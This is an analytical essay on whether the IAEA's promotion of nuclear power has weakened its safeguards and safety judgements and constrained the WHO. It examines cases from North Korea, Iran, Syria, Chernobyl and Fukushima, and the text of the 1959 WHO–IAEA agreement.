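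North Korea was the first country to face the new approach. In 1992 the agency's analysis of samples contradicted the government's account of how much plutonium it had separated. The Director General demanded a special inspection of two sites, North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the Board reported the country to the Security Council.

In 1997 the Board approved the model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that requires a country to describe all its fuel-cycle activities, including research that involves no nuclear material, and to give inspectors much wider access. According to an earlier GAO audit, the agency was moving from checking countries' declarations to judging their nuclear activities as a whole, and it had uncovered undeclared work in some of them. The protocol's weakness is that countries can decline it. In 2007 the IAEA gave 46% of its technical cooperation to 62 countries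 and territories without one in force, including Iran and Syria.

In *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, Roberts argues that promotion still hinders safeguards. Nobody has settled whether technical help, preventing diversion or safety should come first, and Roberts says these conflicting goals sometimes slow the adoption of new safeguards tools. Roberts also points out that the agency itself detected only one of the violators in one group of cases, North Korea. That record could equally reflect the limits on inspectors' access. The pressure to raise the promotion and safeguards budgets together is a more convincing link between promotion and slow reform, though it does not make inspectors soften their reports.

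### Aid for Iran's reactor at Arak

Iran was building a heavy-water research reactor near Arak, a design well suited to producing plutonium. It said the reactor would make medical isotopes, and in 2006 it asked the IAEA for technical cooperation on a project titled "Strengthening Safety Capabilities for the Construction of a Research Reactor". The IAEA's Board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations in September 2005, and in February 2006 had asked it to reconsider building the reactor. The secretariat nevertheless approved the project for funding. The United States and other members objected, and the Board rejected the project.

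One argument for the secretariat's decision is that expert advice might have prevented an accident if Iran was going to build the reactor anyway. But the advice would also have helped Iran finish a plant that could make plutonium for weapons, against the wishes of the agency's own Board. The safeguards department had been reviewing aid projects for two years by then. Either it raised no objection or other officials went ahead despite one, and outsiders cannot tell which because the reviews are confidential. Arak is the clearest case here of promotion leading IAEA staff to a bad decision about weapons. However, the mistake was made in allocating aid, and the inspectors kept reporting what they found in Iran.

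The Board was slow to cut Iran's other aid. Restrictions began only in February 2007, some 17 months after the Board found Iran in breach, and followed a Security Council resolution. IAEA officials told GAO that the Statute gave the secretariat no power to limit aid to a particular country, even one in breach. Article XII gave the Board that power, but the Board chose not to use it. Its members were divided, with 22 voting for the 2005 finding, one against and 12 abstaining. Because the IAEA promoted nuclear technology, it could withhold aid as a penalty, which a pure inspectorate could not have done, but the penalty was of little use without agreement among governments.

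### The reactor study for Syria

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria. The United States later said the building had been a secret reactor, and the IAEA opened an investigation. Syria had already asked the agency for help with a feasibility study for a nuclear power plant. In 2008 the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, argued that it would be inappropriate to block the study before the agency had verified the allegations. Several governments replied that approval would be "wholly inappropriate" while Syria was not cooperating fully. The Board approved the study that November, and the United States allowed it after the IAEA promised to monitor the project closely.

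ElBaradei had a point, since any government could cut off a rival's aid if an accusation were enough. A feasibility study is also a long way from a weapon. But Syria was obstructing the investigation. It let inspectors visit the bombed site once, in June 2008, and then refused further access. If an agency keeps helping a country that is obstructing its investigation, the country has little reason to stop.

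The IAEA could have demanded a special inspection in Syria, as it had in North Korea, but never did. Promotion may have made officials more patient, although they had other reasons to hesitate. Syria would probably have refused, and a divided Board might not have backed the demand. In May 2011 the secretariat concluded that the building was very likely a reactor. In June the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to six, with 11 abstentions and with Russia and China voting against. The aid did not prevent this finding. Syria's refusal of access and the split among member states contributed more to the delay than the feasibility study did.

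### Iran since June 2025

Iran received the most technical cooperation of the four countries on the American list, yet no country has faced more pressure from the Board. On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions. If helping a country made the agency unwilling to accuse it, the agency should have been especially reluctant to accuse Iran.

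Iran is an imperfect test, because it has powerful enemies on the Board who supply both intelligence and votes. A useful comparison is South Korea, which admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium and separated a little plutonium. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. South Korea had cooperated once the experiments came to light, and the quantities were far too small for a weapon, but it was also an American ally with friends on the Board. Promotion is an unlikely reason for the gentler treatment, because South Korea was wealthy and did not depend on IAEA aid.

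Israel attacked Iran the day after the June 2025 finding, and the United States later joined in. Stephanie Liechtenstein (2026) reports in *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* that Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed nuclear sites since the attacks. The agency therefore cannot verify what has happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. Director General Rafael Grossi has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs. On 10 June 2026 the Board voted 21 to three, with ten abstentions, to demand information and access from Iran. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

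In September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for breaching its non-proliferation obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Iran complains that its treatment is too harsh, not too lenient. *Iran slams IAEA resolution, warns it facilitates ‘ultimate collapse’ of non-proliferation regime* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, gives the government's view that American and Israeli attacks caused the standoff. The inspectors have a legal right to check the uranium, but they cannot force their way in. Russia and China could each veto any new Security Council penalties.

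## Has promotion coloured the IAEA's judgement of reactor safety?

Accidents offer the best test of whether the IAEA has judged reactor safety too leniently. The two worst in the history of nuclear power happened in the Soviet Union and Japan. IAEA officials or reviewers had written about each country's reactors or regulator a few years earlier, so it's possible to compare what they wrote with what came out later.

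### How the IAEA judges safety

The agency judges safety against its own written standards. A short set of principles is at the top, followed by requirements and then guides on how to meet them. The Board approves the principles and requirements, and the Director General issues the guides. One requirement in force in 2007 was that a country's nuclear regulator be "effectively independent" of bodies that promote or run nuclear technology. The IAEA would fail that test if it were a national regulator, although it doesn't license any country's reactors.

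The agency applies the standards mainly through peer reviews by invited experts. IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes one such review. The host government chooses the scope, and Japan chose the safety of its nuclear power plants. The regulator then fills in a questionnaire about its own performance and sends the team its laws and internal documents. In Japan, ten experts from nine countries, most of them senior regulators, and a few IAEA staff spent six days interviewing officials and watching an inspection. They gave the regulator recommendations and milder suggestions, and listed "good practices" that other countries might copy.

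The agency described this kind of review as "neither an inspection nor an audit" but a way for regulators to learn from each other. The team can't enforce its advice. Given this format, one would expect a polite report even if the agency had no interest in promoting nuclear power.

### The 1983 article on Soviet reactors

Critics of the IAEA often quote an article its magazine, the *IAEA Bulletin*, published in June 1983, three years before Chernobyl's fourth reactor blew up. In *Nuclear power in the Soviet Union*, Semenov described the country's reactors, including the RBMK, the type at Chernobyl. An RBMK has a large graphite core with well over a thousand tubes running through it, each containing fuel and cooling water. Semenov argued that so many separate cooling circuits made the reactor safer, and that "a serious loss-of-coolant accident is practically impossible".

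The accident doesn't strictly refute that sentence, because Semenov was writing about losing the cooling water through a break in the pipes, and a sudden surge in the nuclear reaction destroyed the Chernobyl reactor. But the separate tubes were much less reassuring than he made them sound. In 1992 the agency's safety advisers concluded that the failure of one tube could have set off an almost identical accident. The enclosure around the core could withstand the steam from only about two burst tubes. If more burst at once, the pressure could lift the 2,000-tonne cover and tear the remaining tubes apart.

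Semenov also left out a 1975 accident at an RBMK near Leningrad, which some experts later saw as a forerunner of Chernobyl. He may not have known much about it, since even the staff at Chernobyl didn't know what had caused it.

A note with the article called it a personal view, and it wasn't the result of an IAEA safety review. Semenov was a Soviet engineer who had worked at his country's first nuclear power plant, and much of the article is about costs, output and nuclear icebreakers, so national pride explains its tone just as well as promotion does. The article is awkward for the agency because Semenov was a Deputy Director General who ran a single Department of Nuclear Energy and Safety. He was responsible for both safety and helping countries build reactors. The IAEA has since put the two jobs in separate departments.

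### Two explanations of Chernobyl

The agency's first explanation of the accident is a better test, because it was a considered judgement by a group of experts. The Director General visited Moscow on 9 May 1986, less than two weeks after the explosion, and the Soviet government offered to share information. According to the IAEA's account from that year, the Board then called a meeting of experts and asked for the results before its meetings in September. Soviet scientists presented their findings in Vienna in the last week of August. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the Director General, wrote up the conclusions with the Soviet scientists in the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually known as INSAG-1. The agency's catalogue calls it an "agreed report".

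INSAG-1 mostly followed the Soviet account, which attributed the accident to an unlikely series of rule violations by the operators. INSAG revised much of this view in INSAG-7, published as *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), after two Soviet committees had re-examined the evidence.

The cooling water in an RBMK absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. When the water turns to steam it absorbs fewer, so in some conditions the reaction speeds up, which produces more heat and more steam. Operators hold the reaction back with rods that absorb neutrons, and in an emergency they drive all of them into the core. But most of the rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. If a rod started from its highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core before the absorber got there, so an emergency shutdown could briefly speed up the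 reaction there. The rods also took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

On the night of the Chernobyl accident, the operators were testing whether a slowing turbine could keep the cooling pumps running. They couldn't get the reactor up to the planned 700 megawatts of heat, so they ran the test at 200 with almost all the control rods pulled out. As the pumps slowed, more of the cooling water turned to steam. INSAG concluded in 1992 that the emergency shutdown that followed had probably made things much worse.

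| What happened | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| The reactor ran below 700 megawatts | The rules forbade it | No rule forbade it, but one should have |
| Its power fell suddenly to 30 megawatts | Operator error | Probably no operator error as such |
| The operators blocked the emergency cooling system | A violation | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval, which they had; it did not affect the accident |
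| They blocked an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | This shutdown would have saved the reactor | The rules required the block, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| They left too few rods in the core | A violation | A violation, and more dangerous than INSAG had realised, but the operators did not know why it mattered for safety |

The first report, INSAG-1, did find some fault with the design. It judged the shutdown system too slow, and its first recommendation was that designers should make plants as resistant as possible to operators' mistakes. By the time of INSAG-7, the group's view of who was to blame had changed a lot, but it still thought that some of the operators' decisions were very bad, especially changing the test on the spot, and it did not withdraw INSAG-1.

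The main reason was that Soviet experts had withheld the most important fact in Vienna in August 1986. Engineers had discovered the problem with the rods in 1983 at Ignalina, an RBMK plant in Lithuania. The chief designer had told the other plants about it and promised changes that he never made. INSAG wrote in 1992 that its first account would have been different if the Soviet experts had mentioned this.

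INSAG could have been more sceptical, though. By its own later account, its members found the Soviet explanation plausible and "made no attempt to generate alternative scenarios". Later in 1986, some other analysts used the data released in Vienna and found it hard to reproduce the power surge from steam alone, so they looked for another cause. Western researchers were apparently the first to suggest publicly that the rods were responsible, and Soviet experts admitted it in 1987. The information available in Vienna was therefore enough to raise doubts that steam alone caused the surge, if not to identify the other cause within a few weeks. INSAG did warn that some details would probably turn out to be wrong.

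The IAEA's duty to promote nuclear power is a poor explanation for why it blamed the Chernobyl operators. Every country with reactors has operators who make mistakes, but only the Soviet Union had built RBMKs, so anyone trying to protect the nuclear industry elsewhere would have preferred to blame the design. The pressure more likely came from the Board's deadline and the agency's need for Soviet cooperation, since nobody else had the data. An international safety agency with no promotional duties would have faced the same pressures.

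The delay is harder to excuse. The Soviet Union admitted the rod problem in 1987, but INSAG did not publish its correction until November 1992. The revised report called it "reprehensible" that such a defect had been known for so long without anyone removing it. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, so writing this carried less diplomatic risk. The agency may have delayed to protect a member state, or INSAG may have been waiting for the new Soviet studies. A critic argued in Nuclear Engineering International that INSAG was still wrong about the temperature of the cooling water, a point the critic had raised with the Director General in 1987.

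Meanwhile, the agency had begun to examine Soviet-designed reactors directly. *Programs to Improve Nuclear Power Safety Around the World* describes a programme that started in 1990 with the oldest pressurised-water models and added the RBMK in 1992. By late 1994 its experts had identified shortcomings in every Soviet type and ranked them by urgency. In 1991, after visiting Kozloduy in Bulgaria, IAEA experts advised against running its four oldest reactors until Bulgaria had fixed the worst defects. The advice was unwelcome because Bulgaria relied heavily on the plant for electricity. It shows that the agency's safety staff could be severe while the agency was promoting nuclear power.

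### Japan's regulator before and after Fukushima

Japan is a more serious case for the IAEA, because the 2007 reviewers assessed the regulator's independence, which later inquiries found missing. The regulator at the time, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was attached to an energy agency that promoted nuclear power, and both belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). The reviewers nevertheless found NISA "effectively independent" of the energy agency, as the IAEA's standards required. They noted that the law required the minister to put safety first if it conflicted with promotion, and only suggested that future legislation could make NISA's independence clearer.

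They also thought NISA tended to direct and overrule the power companies without listening to them enough, and encouraged it to build relations that were frank and open, yet formal. Five years later a Japanese parliamentary inquiry came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the inquiry found "regulatory capture" in relations between NISA and the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima plant. Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Blame Belongs with Top Leaders at Utilities, Government and Regulators* describes the inquiry's evidence of long-standing collusion between regulators and the industry.

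A regulator can be overbearing about paperwork and weak on the decisions that cost companies a lot of money, so the reviewers may have described accurately what they saw. But they clearly missed the larger problem. The IAEA sent another team after the accident in 2011, and *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (The Japan Times, 2011) reports that the agency called for a more independent system of regulation. Japan replaced NISA the following year.

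The reviewers did better on severe accidents, which are worse than a plant's designers had planned for. They found that Japan had no legal rules for such accidents because it considered its plants safe enough already, and that companies prepared for them voluntarily. They suggested that NISA develop a more systematic approach. This mattered in March 2011, when a tsunami cut off almost all power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant and its operators had neither suitable instructions nor training for what followed. But the 2007 summary did not include severe accidents among its five matters for priority attention, which included staffing and management systems. A minister who read only the summary would have learned that Japan had a comprehensive legal framework and that further improvements were under way.

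A warning came on 16 July 2007, 16 days after the reviewers finished, when an earthquake shook the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa power plant, which they had visited. IAEA experts who examined the plant found that the shaking had "very significantly exceeded" what its designers had allowed for, according to Trend, an Azerbaijani news agency. They also found no significant damage to the parts important to nuclear safety. Both findings were correct, but the second may have encouraged the belief that Japanese plants had plenty of safety margin.

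The IAEA's 2015 report, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, is much tougher. About 180 experts from 42 countries worked on it. The Director General, Yukiya Amano, himself a Japanese diplomat, wrote in the foreword that people in Japan had widely assumed a severe accident was "simply unthinkable", and that neither the regulators nor the government had challenged this. The experts found that Japanese rules had fallen short of international practice on severe accidents and on reassessing natural hazards. They also found that officials had sometimes avoided updating rules or holding complex emergency drills, for fear that the public would conclude the plants weren't safe.

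The agency was less critical of itself. Its experts correctly pointed out that Japan had not followed up the 2007 advice on severe accidents. But they repeated the review team's conclusion that NISA had been effectively independent, without discussing whether it was wrong. They also wrote that the team had wanted the law to reflect NISA's independence from METI, when the team had suggested that it reflect NISA's independence from the energy agency inside METI. This small change makes the team's warning look stronger than it was.

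Some critics blame promotion for the mistake in 2007. An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2012), an American news site, extended the charge of regulatory capture to nuclear agencies everywhere, "right up to" the IAEA. The parliamentary findings it quoted, however, were about the Japanese government, its regulators and TEPCO. The IAEA's staff organised the review, but most of those who made the judgement were foreign safety regulators. The head of the French regulator led the team, with a Finnish colleague as his deputy, and neither had a duty to promote nuclear power.

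The way the review was done explains more than promotion does. The reviewers had six days, relied on documents and interviews that NISA arranged, and compared Japan's laws and procedures with a written standard, which rarely reveals collusion. Reviewers may also be lenient because they expect their own countries to be reviewed. France had undergone the first full review of this kind only the year before. Promotion could still have had an indirect effect, by making the agency want to keep reviews friendly so that governments interested in nuclear power would keep inviting them. There is no direct evidence of that in Japan's case, and an agency devoted only to safety would also have needed invitations.

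Criticism can achieve very little without the authority to enforce it. In 2016 another IAEA team told Japan's new regulator to improve its inspections and its staff's skills. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who worked with the team, said the 2007 reviewers had already raised the problem with inspections and Japan had never acted on it, according to Phys.org's *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016). Japan has continued to invite reviews. The latest took place in January and February 2026, and the agency sent its report in May, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026).

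### Fukushima's treated water

After the accident, TEPCO had to store huge quantities of contaminated water at Fukushima. A treatment plant called ALPS removes most of the radioactive substances but leaves tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that is very hard to separate from water. In April 2021 Japan decided to release the treated water gradually into the Pacific, and soon afterwards asked the IAEA to review the plan's safety.

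The order of events determined what the agency assessed. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Publication of the IAEA Comprehensive Report on the Safety Review* (2023) dates the terms of reference to July 2021, three months after the decision to release the water. According to *IAEA Comprehensive Report on the Safety of "ALPS Treated Water"*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, the review covered the safety of the water and how Japan regulated its release, and laboratories took their own samples to check TEPCO's measurements. TEPCO's *Safety review by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* records that outside experts from 11 countries, including China, South Korea and the Marshall Islands, advised the agency's staff. Some of these experts came from countries where people strongly opposed the release.

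In July 2023 the IAEA concluded that Japan's plan to release treated water from the Fukushima Daiichi plant met international safety standards and would have a "negligible radiological impact on people and the environment". It did not decide whether releasing the water was better than storing it for longer or disposing of it another way. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, wrote in the report's foreword that the release was Japan's decision and that the report was "neither a recommendation nor an endorsement". Many people understandably took it as an endorsement anyway, particularly as he handed it to the Japanese prime minister in person.

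China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs complained that the IAEA had not examined whether the release was justified or whether the treatment plant would keep working well in the long term, and said that not all the experts had agreed with the conclusion. Wang and Mo (2023), in *China slams IAEA's 'nod' for Japan's plan*, quote China's ambassador to Japan, Wu Jianghao, who said the agency was not an appropriate body to judge the long-term effects on marine life and health because it promotes nuclear technology. Their article, published in the state-run China Daily, also repeats, without proof, an allegation by unnamed sources that Japan had paid the agency to influence the report.

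Wu's complaint about scope is fair. He said that Japan had refused to let the agency assess the alternatives, and the IAEA's review does not show whether Japan chose the best option. But this limit came from the terms of the invitation and would have applied to any other reviewer who accepted them.

His argument about promotion is weaker. It is a reason to check the agency's findings, but it isn't evidence of a wrong measurement or a faulty dose estimate. China also promotes nuclear power, and its own reactors release tritium into the sea. The IAEA's conclusion that the planned release would not expose people to a significant dose looks sound. It rests on measurements that other laboratories can repeat, and the agency's later monitoring has found tritium levels well below Japan's limits. Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna has told the Board that TEPCO discharged more than 90,000 cubic metres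 of water in the first 12 batches.

The dual mandate still did some damage here, because a hostile government could use it to dismiss the findings without engaging with them. Grossi's assurance that the review was "impartial, independent and objective" could not settle the matter. More outside checking was a better answer, and in September 2024 Japan and China announced that countries including China could take part in sampling under the IAEA's supervision.

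### Advocacy since 2024

The agency now promotes nuclear power more openly than it did when it reviewed NISA. In March 2024 Grossi and the Belgian prime minister hosted a summit on nuclear energy in Brussels, where representatives of more than 30 countries pledged to help nuclear power reach its full potential. In June 2025 the World Bank dropped its ban on financing nuclear power plants, which it had last done in 1959, and later that month it signed a partnership with the IAEA. The agency agreed to help the bank learn more about nuclear power, support extending the lives of existing reactors, and speed up the development of small ones. France arranged a second summit in Paris for March 2026.

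The World Bank partnership creates a fairly direct conflict between the IAEA's mandates. A country that wants a loan for a reactor will need to show that its regulator is competent, and an IAEA review is an obvious way to do it. If the reviewers find serious problems, they may hold up a project that their Director General has encouraged. But lenders can require a country to fix those problems before lending, which would give the reviewers' advice some of the force it lacked in Japan. It is too early to tell whether the partnership will weaken or strengthen the reviews.

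The IAEA usually replies to its critics that each country decides for itself whether to use nuclear power, and that the agency helps those that do to use it safely. It can also argue that promotion gives it a strong interest in safety, because one bad accident can turn voters against reactors all over the world. This is a serious argument, since several countries abandoned or delayed their nuclear plans after Chernobyl and Fukushima. In a 2015 foreword, Amano wrote that "safety must always come first" and that he expected nuclear power to keep growing.

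But an interest in avoiding accidents isn't quite the same as an interest in reporting risks. Japanese officials who avoided emergency drills didn't want an accident either, but they were worried about public confidence. A Director General who is trying to persuade governments to build reactors has reason to worry about public confidence too.

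## Does the 1959 agreement give the IAEA a veto over the WHO?

The 1959 agreement does not give the IAEA a veto. It obliges the IAEA and the WHO to consult each other and try to settle their differences, but neither has to drop its plans if they can't agree. Critics disagree partly because of the words "mutual agreement" in the consultation clause, and partly because they think the WHO behaves as if it needed permission. A comment piece in The Guardian (2009), written for the agreement's fiftieth anniversary, called the result an "effective veto" on anything the WHO does about nuclear power. The text is enough to answer the legal part of this charge, but the WHO's behaviour is harder to establish. Some of the best early evidence comes from a quarrel between the two organisations in 1963 and 1964.

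### What the articles require

The IAEA's *Agreement between the International Atomic Energy Agency and the World Health Organization* (1958) records that the agency's Board approved the text on 18 September 1958 and passed it to the General Conference. The World Health Assembly, in which all the WHO's members vote, also had to approve it, and did so on 28 May 1959. The WHO prints the final version in a collection that opens with its *Agreement between the World Health Organization and the Pan American Health Organization* (1949). This version differs from the one the IAEA's Board approved only in punctuation and a word or two.

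In Article I(2), the WHO recognises that the IAEA has "the primary responsibility" for encouraging, assisting and coordinating research on peaceful atomic energy, and its development and practical use. The same sentence preserves the WHO's right to concern itself with international health work, "including research, in all its aspects". Research on a better reactor therefore falls mainly to the IAEA, while a study of whether people who live near reactors get more leukaemia is fairly clearly health research. Radiation protection falls within both agencies' work, because dose limits protect health and also govern how nuclear plants are run. The agreement does not settle which agency has final authority over dose limits.

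The WHO recognises the IAEA's primary responsibility for atomic energy, but the IAEA does not recognise the WHO as having primary responsibility for health. This recognition gave the IAEA little that it didn't already have. The IAEA's agreement with the UN, which Article I(2) refers to, had already recognised the agency as responsible for international activities on the peaceful uses of atomic energy (United Nations, 1957).

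The consultation clause, Article I(3), applies when either organisation proposes to start something on a subject in which the other "has or may have a substantial interest". It must then consult the other "with a view to adjusting the matter by mutual agreement". The words "with a view to" make agreement the purpose of the consultation, which may fail. Critics read agreement as a condition for starting the work, but the drafters neither forbade either side to go ahead without consent nor provided a way out of a deadlock, such as an arbitrator or a deadline. They would probably have done both if they had meant to require consent.

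An arbitration tribunal considered a similar question in 1957, after Spain objected to France's plan to divert water from Lake Lanoux, in the Pyrenees. The tribunal held that France had to consult Spain and take its interests seriously, but did not need its consent. The case is only an analogy, because it concerned two states and a different treaty, but it shows that lawyers of the time distinguished between a duty to consult and a duty to obtain agreement.

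The clause also binds both organisations. If it gives the IAEA a veto over the WHO's studies, it must also give the WHO a veto over the IAEA's dose limits and its help with radiotherapy, because the WHO has a substantial interest in both. Few people who believe the IAEA has a veto seem to think the WHO has one too. The duty to consult can still affect the two organisations unequally, because consultation takes time, and delay hurts an organisation that wants a new study more than one that would prefer not to have it.

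Article III requires the two secretariats to keep each other "fully informed" about planned work that may interest them both. But either may withhold information if it judges that sharing it would break the confidence of a member state or anyone else who supplied it, "or otherwise interfere with the orderly conduct of its operations". This exception is very wide because the organisation holding the information decides when it applies. The IAEA could use it to withhold a government's private account of an accident, for example. It could not use it to stop the WHO publishing its own findings, because the article only allows each organisation to withhold information from the other.

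Under Article XII, either organisation can ask for a revision. If they cannot agree on one, either may end the agreement on 31 December of any year by giving notice by 30 June. The WHO could therefore leave six months after giving notice, or eighteen if it just missed the deadline. It has not used this right. Its members may not find the agreement very restrictive, or some may be content with the restriction, since many member governments also run nuclear power plants.

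### If the IAEA objected to a cancer study

Suppose the WHO wants to compare cancer rates in a dozen countries between children who live near nuclear power plants and children who live further away, and the IAEA thinks this is a bad idea.

The IAEA has a substantial interest, so the WHO must consult it before starting. The WHO should also have already told the IAEA about the plan under Article III. Article VII requires the two to consult on statistical projects of common interest, and a cancer study is probably one.

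The IAEA might argue that doses near a normally running plant are far too small to cause a detectable number of cancers, so any cluster the researchers found would probably be due to chance but would still frighten people. That could be good scientific advice or an attempt to protect the reputation of reactors, and the WHO might not be able to tell which. The two agencies could refer the question to a joint committee under Article V. They might agree to measure doses directly or to enlarge the study, in which case the consultation would have improved it.

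If the two agencies don't agree, the IAEA can take its objection to the WHO's governing bodies. IAEA representatives may attend the World Health Assembly, and the WHO's Executive Board where appropriate, and speak without voting. After preliminary consultations, the IAEA can also have an item placed on the provisional agenda, with a memorandum to explain it. But the decision remains with the WHO and its members. Once the WHO has consulted properly, it can start the study and cite its right under Article I(2) to do health research in all its aspects.

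The IAEA can then do very little under the agreement, which does not provide for a tribunal or a penalty. It can ask for a revision and, if the WHO refuses, give notice to leave. Leaving would be an odd way to stop the study, because it would end the WHO's duty to consult. The IAEA would have a better complaint if the WHO had started the study without consulting it, which would be a breach, but the remedies would be the same.

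The IAEA could make the study harder by refusing to share data. However, the researchers would mainly need records of radioactive releases and cancer cases, which belong to plant operators and governments. A government that closed its cancer register to the WHO would do more damage to the study than the IAEA could. Governments also approve the WHO's budget and could refuse to fund the study without relying on the agreement.

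The agreement is most likely to restrain the WHO before anyone makes a formal proposal. The words "may have a substantial interest" cover most of what the WHO could do about ionizing radiation, and consultation has no time limit. A WHO official with a small budget might decide that a study was not worth months of argument with the IAEA. The official would then never propose it, so outsiders would see no objection from the IAEA.

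### Is it a standard agreement?

On 23 April 2011 the WHO answered its critics in a question-and-answer document about Chernobyl. It called the agreement "a standard agreement", similar to those it has with other UN agencies, and said that it had "never once been used to stop or restrict WHO’s work". It added that the agreement did not make either organisation subordinate to the other.

The WHO's other agreements only partly support the word "standard". The table compares the agreements the WHO made with the International Labour Organisation (ILO), the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the UN's educational and scientific organisation UNESCO, and its industrial development organisation UNIDO. It also includes the IAEA's agreement with UNESCO. The text of that agreement appears in the UN Economic and Social Council's *Inter-Agency Agreements and Agreements between Agencies and Other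 Inter-Governmental Organizations* (1958).

| Agreement | Who has "primary responsibility" | When one must consult the other about a new activity | What either may withhold | How either can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO–ILO, 1948 | Not assigned | Statistical projects only | Confidential material | By notice, if they cannot agree on a revision |
| WHO–FAO, 1948 | Not assigned | Statistical projects only | Confidential material | No provision |
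| WHO–UNESCO, 1948 | WHO, for research and education in health and medicine | If it is doubtful whose job it is; also statistical projects | Confidential material | By notice, if they cannot agree on a revision |
| IAEA–UNESCO, 1958 | IAEA, for peaceful atomic energy | Whenever the other may have a substantial interest | Confidential material, or anything that would interfere with its operations | By notice |
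| WHO–IAEA, 1959 | IAEA, for peaceful atomic energy | Whenever the other may have a substantial interest; also statistical projects | Confidential material, or anything that would interfere with its operations | By notice, if they cannot agree on a revision |
| WHO–UNIDO, 1989 | Not assigned | Statistical projects only | Confidential material | By notice |

All of the WHO's agreements in the table contain a general promise to cooperate closely and consult regularly. But the ILO and the FAO have no right to be consulted whenever the WHO plans something that might interest them, even though both have an interest in health, the ILO because of dangerous workplaces and the FAO because of food. UNESCO has a right to be consulted only if it and the WHO are unsure which of them is responsible for an activity.

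Critics are right that the WHO accepted weaker terms from the IAEA than it had obtained from UNESCO. In 1948 it persuaded UNESCO to recognise the WHO's primary responsibility for research and education in health and medicine. In 1959 the WHO recognised the IAEA's primary responsibility for atomic energy without getting the same recognition for health in return.

The same agreement also weakens their strongest textual argument, because it contains the phrase "adjusting the matter by mutual agreement" word for word. It would be strange if those words let UNESCO forbid a medical study, when the paragraph before them gives the WHO the primary responsibility for medical research. They make more sense as an ordinary instruction to resolve an overlap between the two agencies' work. The 1959 drafters probably borrowed the phrase and attached it to a much broader duty to consult.

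The 1959 agreement looks much more ordinary beside the IAEA's other agreements. The IAEA's *Co-operation Agreements Between the Agency, the United Nations and Specialized Agencies* lists relationship agreements with eight UN agencies, including the WHO. UNESCO recognised the same "primary responsibility" in 1958 and accepted an equally broad duty to consult. Its agreement is stricter about timing, since each organisation must consult the other before adopting a programme or starting an activity, but it does not contain the words "mutual agreement". The ILO also recognised the IAEA's primary responsibility, in the draft published as the IAEA's *Agreement between the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Labour Organisation*. In the *Agreement between the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Food and Agriculture*, the FAO was more guarded, recognising "the responsibilities"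 that the IAEA has under its Statute without calling them primary.

The IAEA therefore seems to have wanted similar terms from several agencies, rather than terms designed to silence the WHO. The WHO would have had a better defence if it had compared the agreement with the IAEA's other agreements instead of its own.

The WHO's defence of Article III has the same weakness. It called the confidentiality clause a standard provision, also found in its agreements with the UN, the ILO, the FAO, UNESCO and UNIDO. Those agreements protect confidential material in a few words at the start of a promise to exchange information, but none of them has the paragraph that lets the holder of information judge for itself what to withhold, or the exception for anything that might disrupt its operations. The IAEA's agreement with UNESCO does have that paragraph.

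The WHO gave patients' clinical records as an example of what the clause protects. Those records are a good reason to have a confidentiality clause, but the shorter version would protect them just as well. The longer version suits the IAEA, whose inspectors learn commercial and military secrets and which depends on governments to let them in. A government might reasonably want to know that what it told the IAEA about its uranium would not automatically go to the WHO. The longer version would also cover embarrassing information about an accident.

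### The contest over radiation, 1953 to 1964

The agreement's early years are a reasonable test of the claim that nobody has ever used it to restrict the WHO. The WHO had wanted a leading role in radiation protection before the IAEA existed. In 1950 an international congress of radiologists asked it to take up the subject, and in 1953 Austria formally asked it to set worldwide exposure limits for workers and the public. Rentetzi also dates the WHO's first plans for a radiation programme to 1953.

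In January 1954 a report prepared for the WHO recommended legally binding rules to protect whole populations, including people who lived near nuclear plants. The WHO's Executive Board was divided, and an American and a Belgian member strongly opposed the plan. The WHO's Constitution allows it to make binding regulations on only five subjects, such as the spread of disease and the safety of medicines sold internationally, and radiation is not one of them. Marcolino Candau, a Brazilian doctor who had become Director-General in 1953, pointed out that the WHO could still propose a convention or make recommendations.

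The WHO did not get its binding limits. By 1956, according to Rentetzi, the World Health Assembly had recognised radiation protection as a global public health issue, and the WHO had taken on training workers, collecting medical information and cooperating with technical bodies on standards. This left the limits to others. The WHO's Constitution and opposition among its members had led it to accept this smaller role three years before it had any agreement with the IAEA.

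The Statute then gave the IAEA a duty to set safety standards. Rentetzi considers this the decisive change, because no other UN agency was responsible by statute for radiation standards across every use. In 1958 John McCone, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, urged the IAEA to produce global safety standards. His commission made America's nuclear weapons and promoted civilian nuclear power, and it had paid for much of the research behind radiation limits. Governments had already given the IAEA the power to set standards in 1956, so the 1959 agreement did not transfer that power from the WHO.

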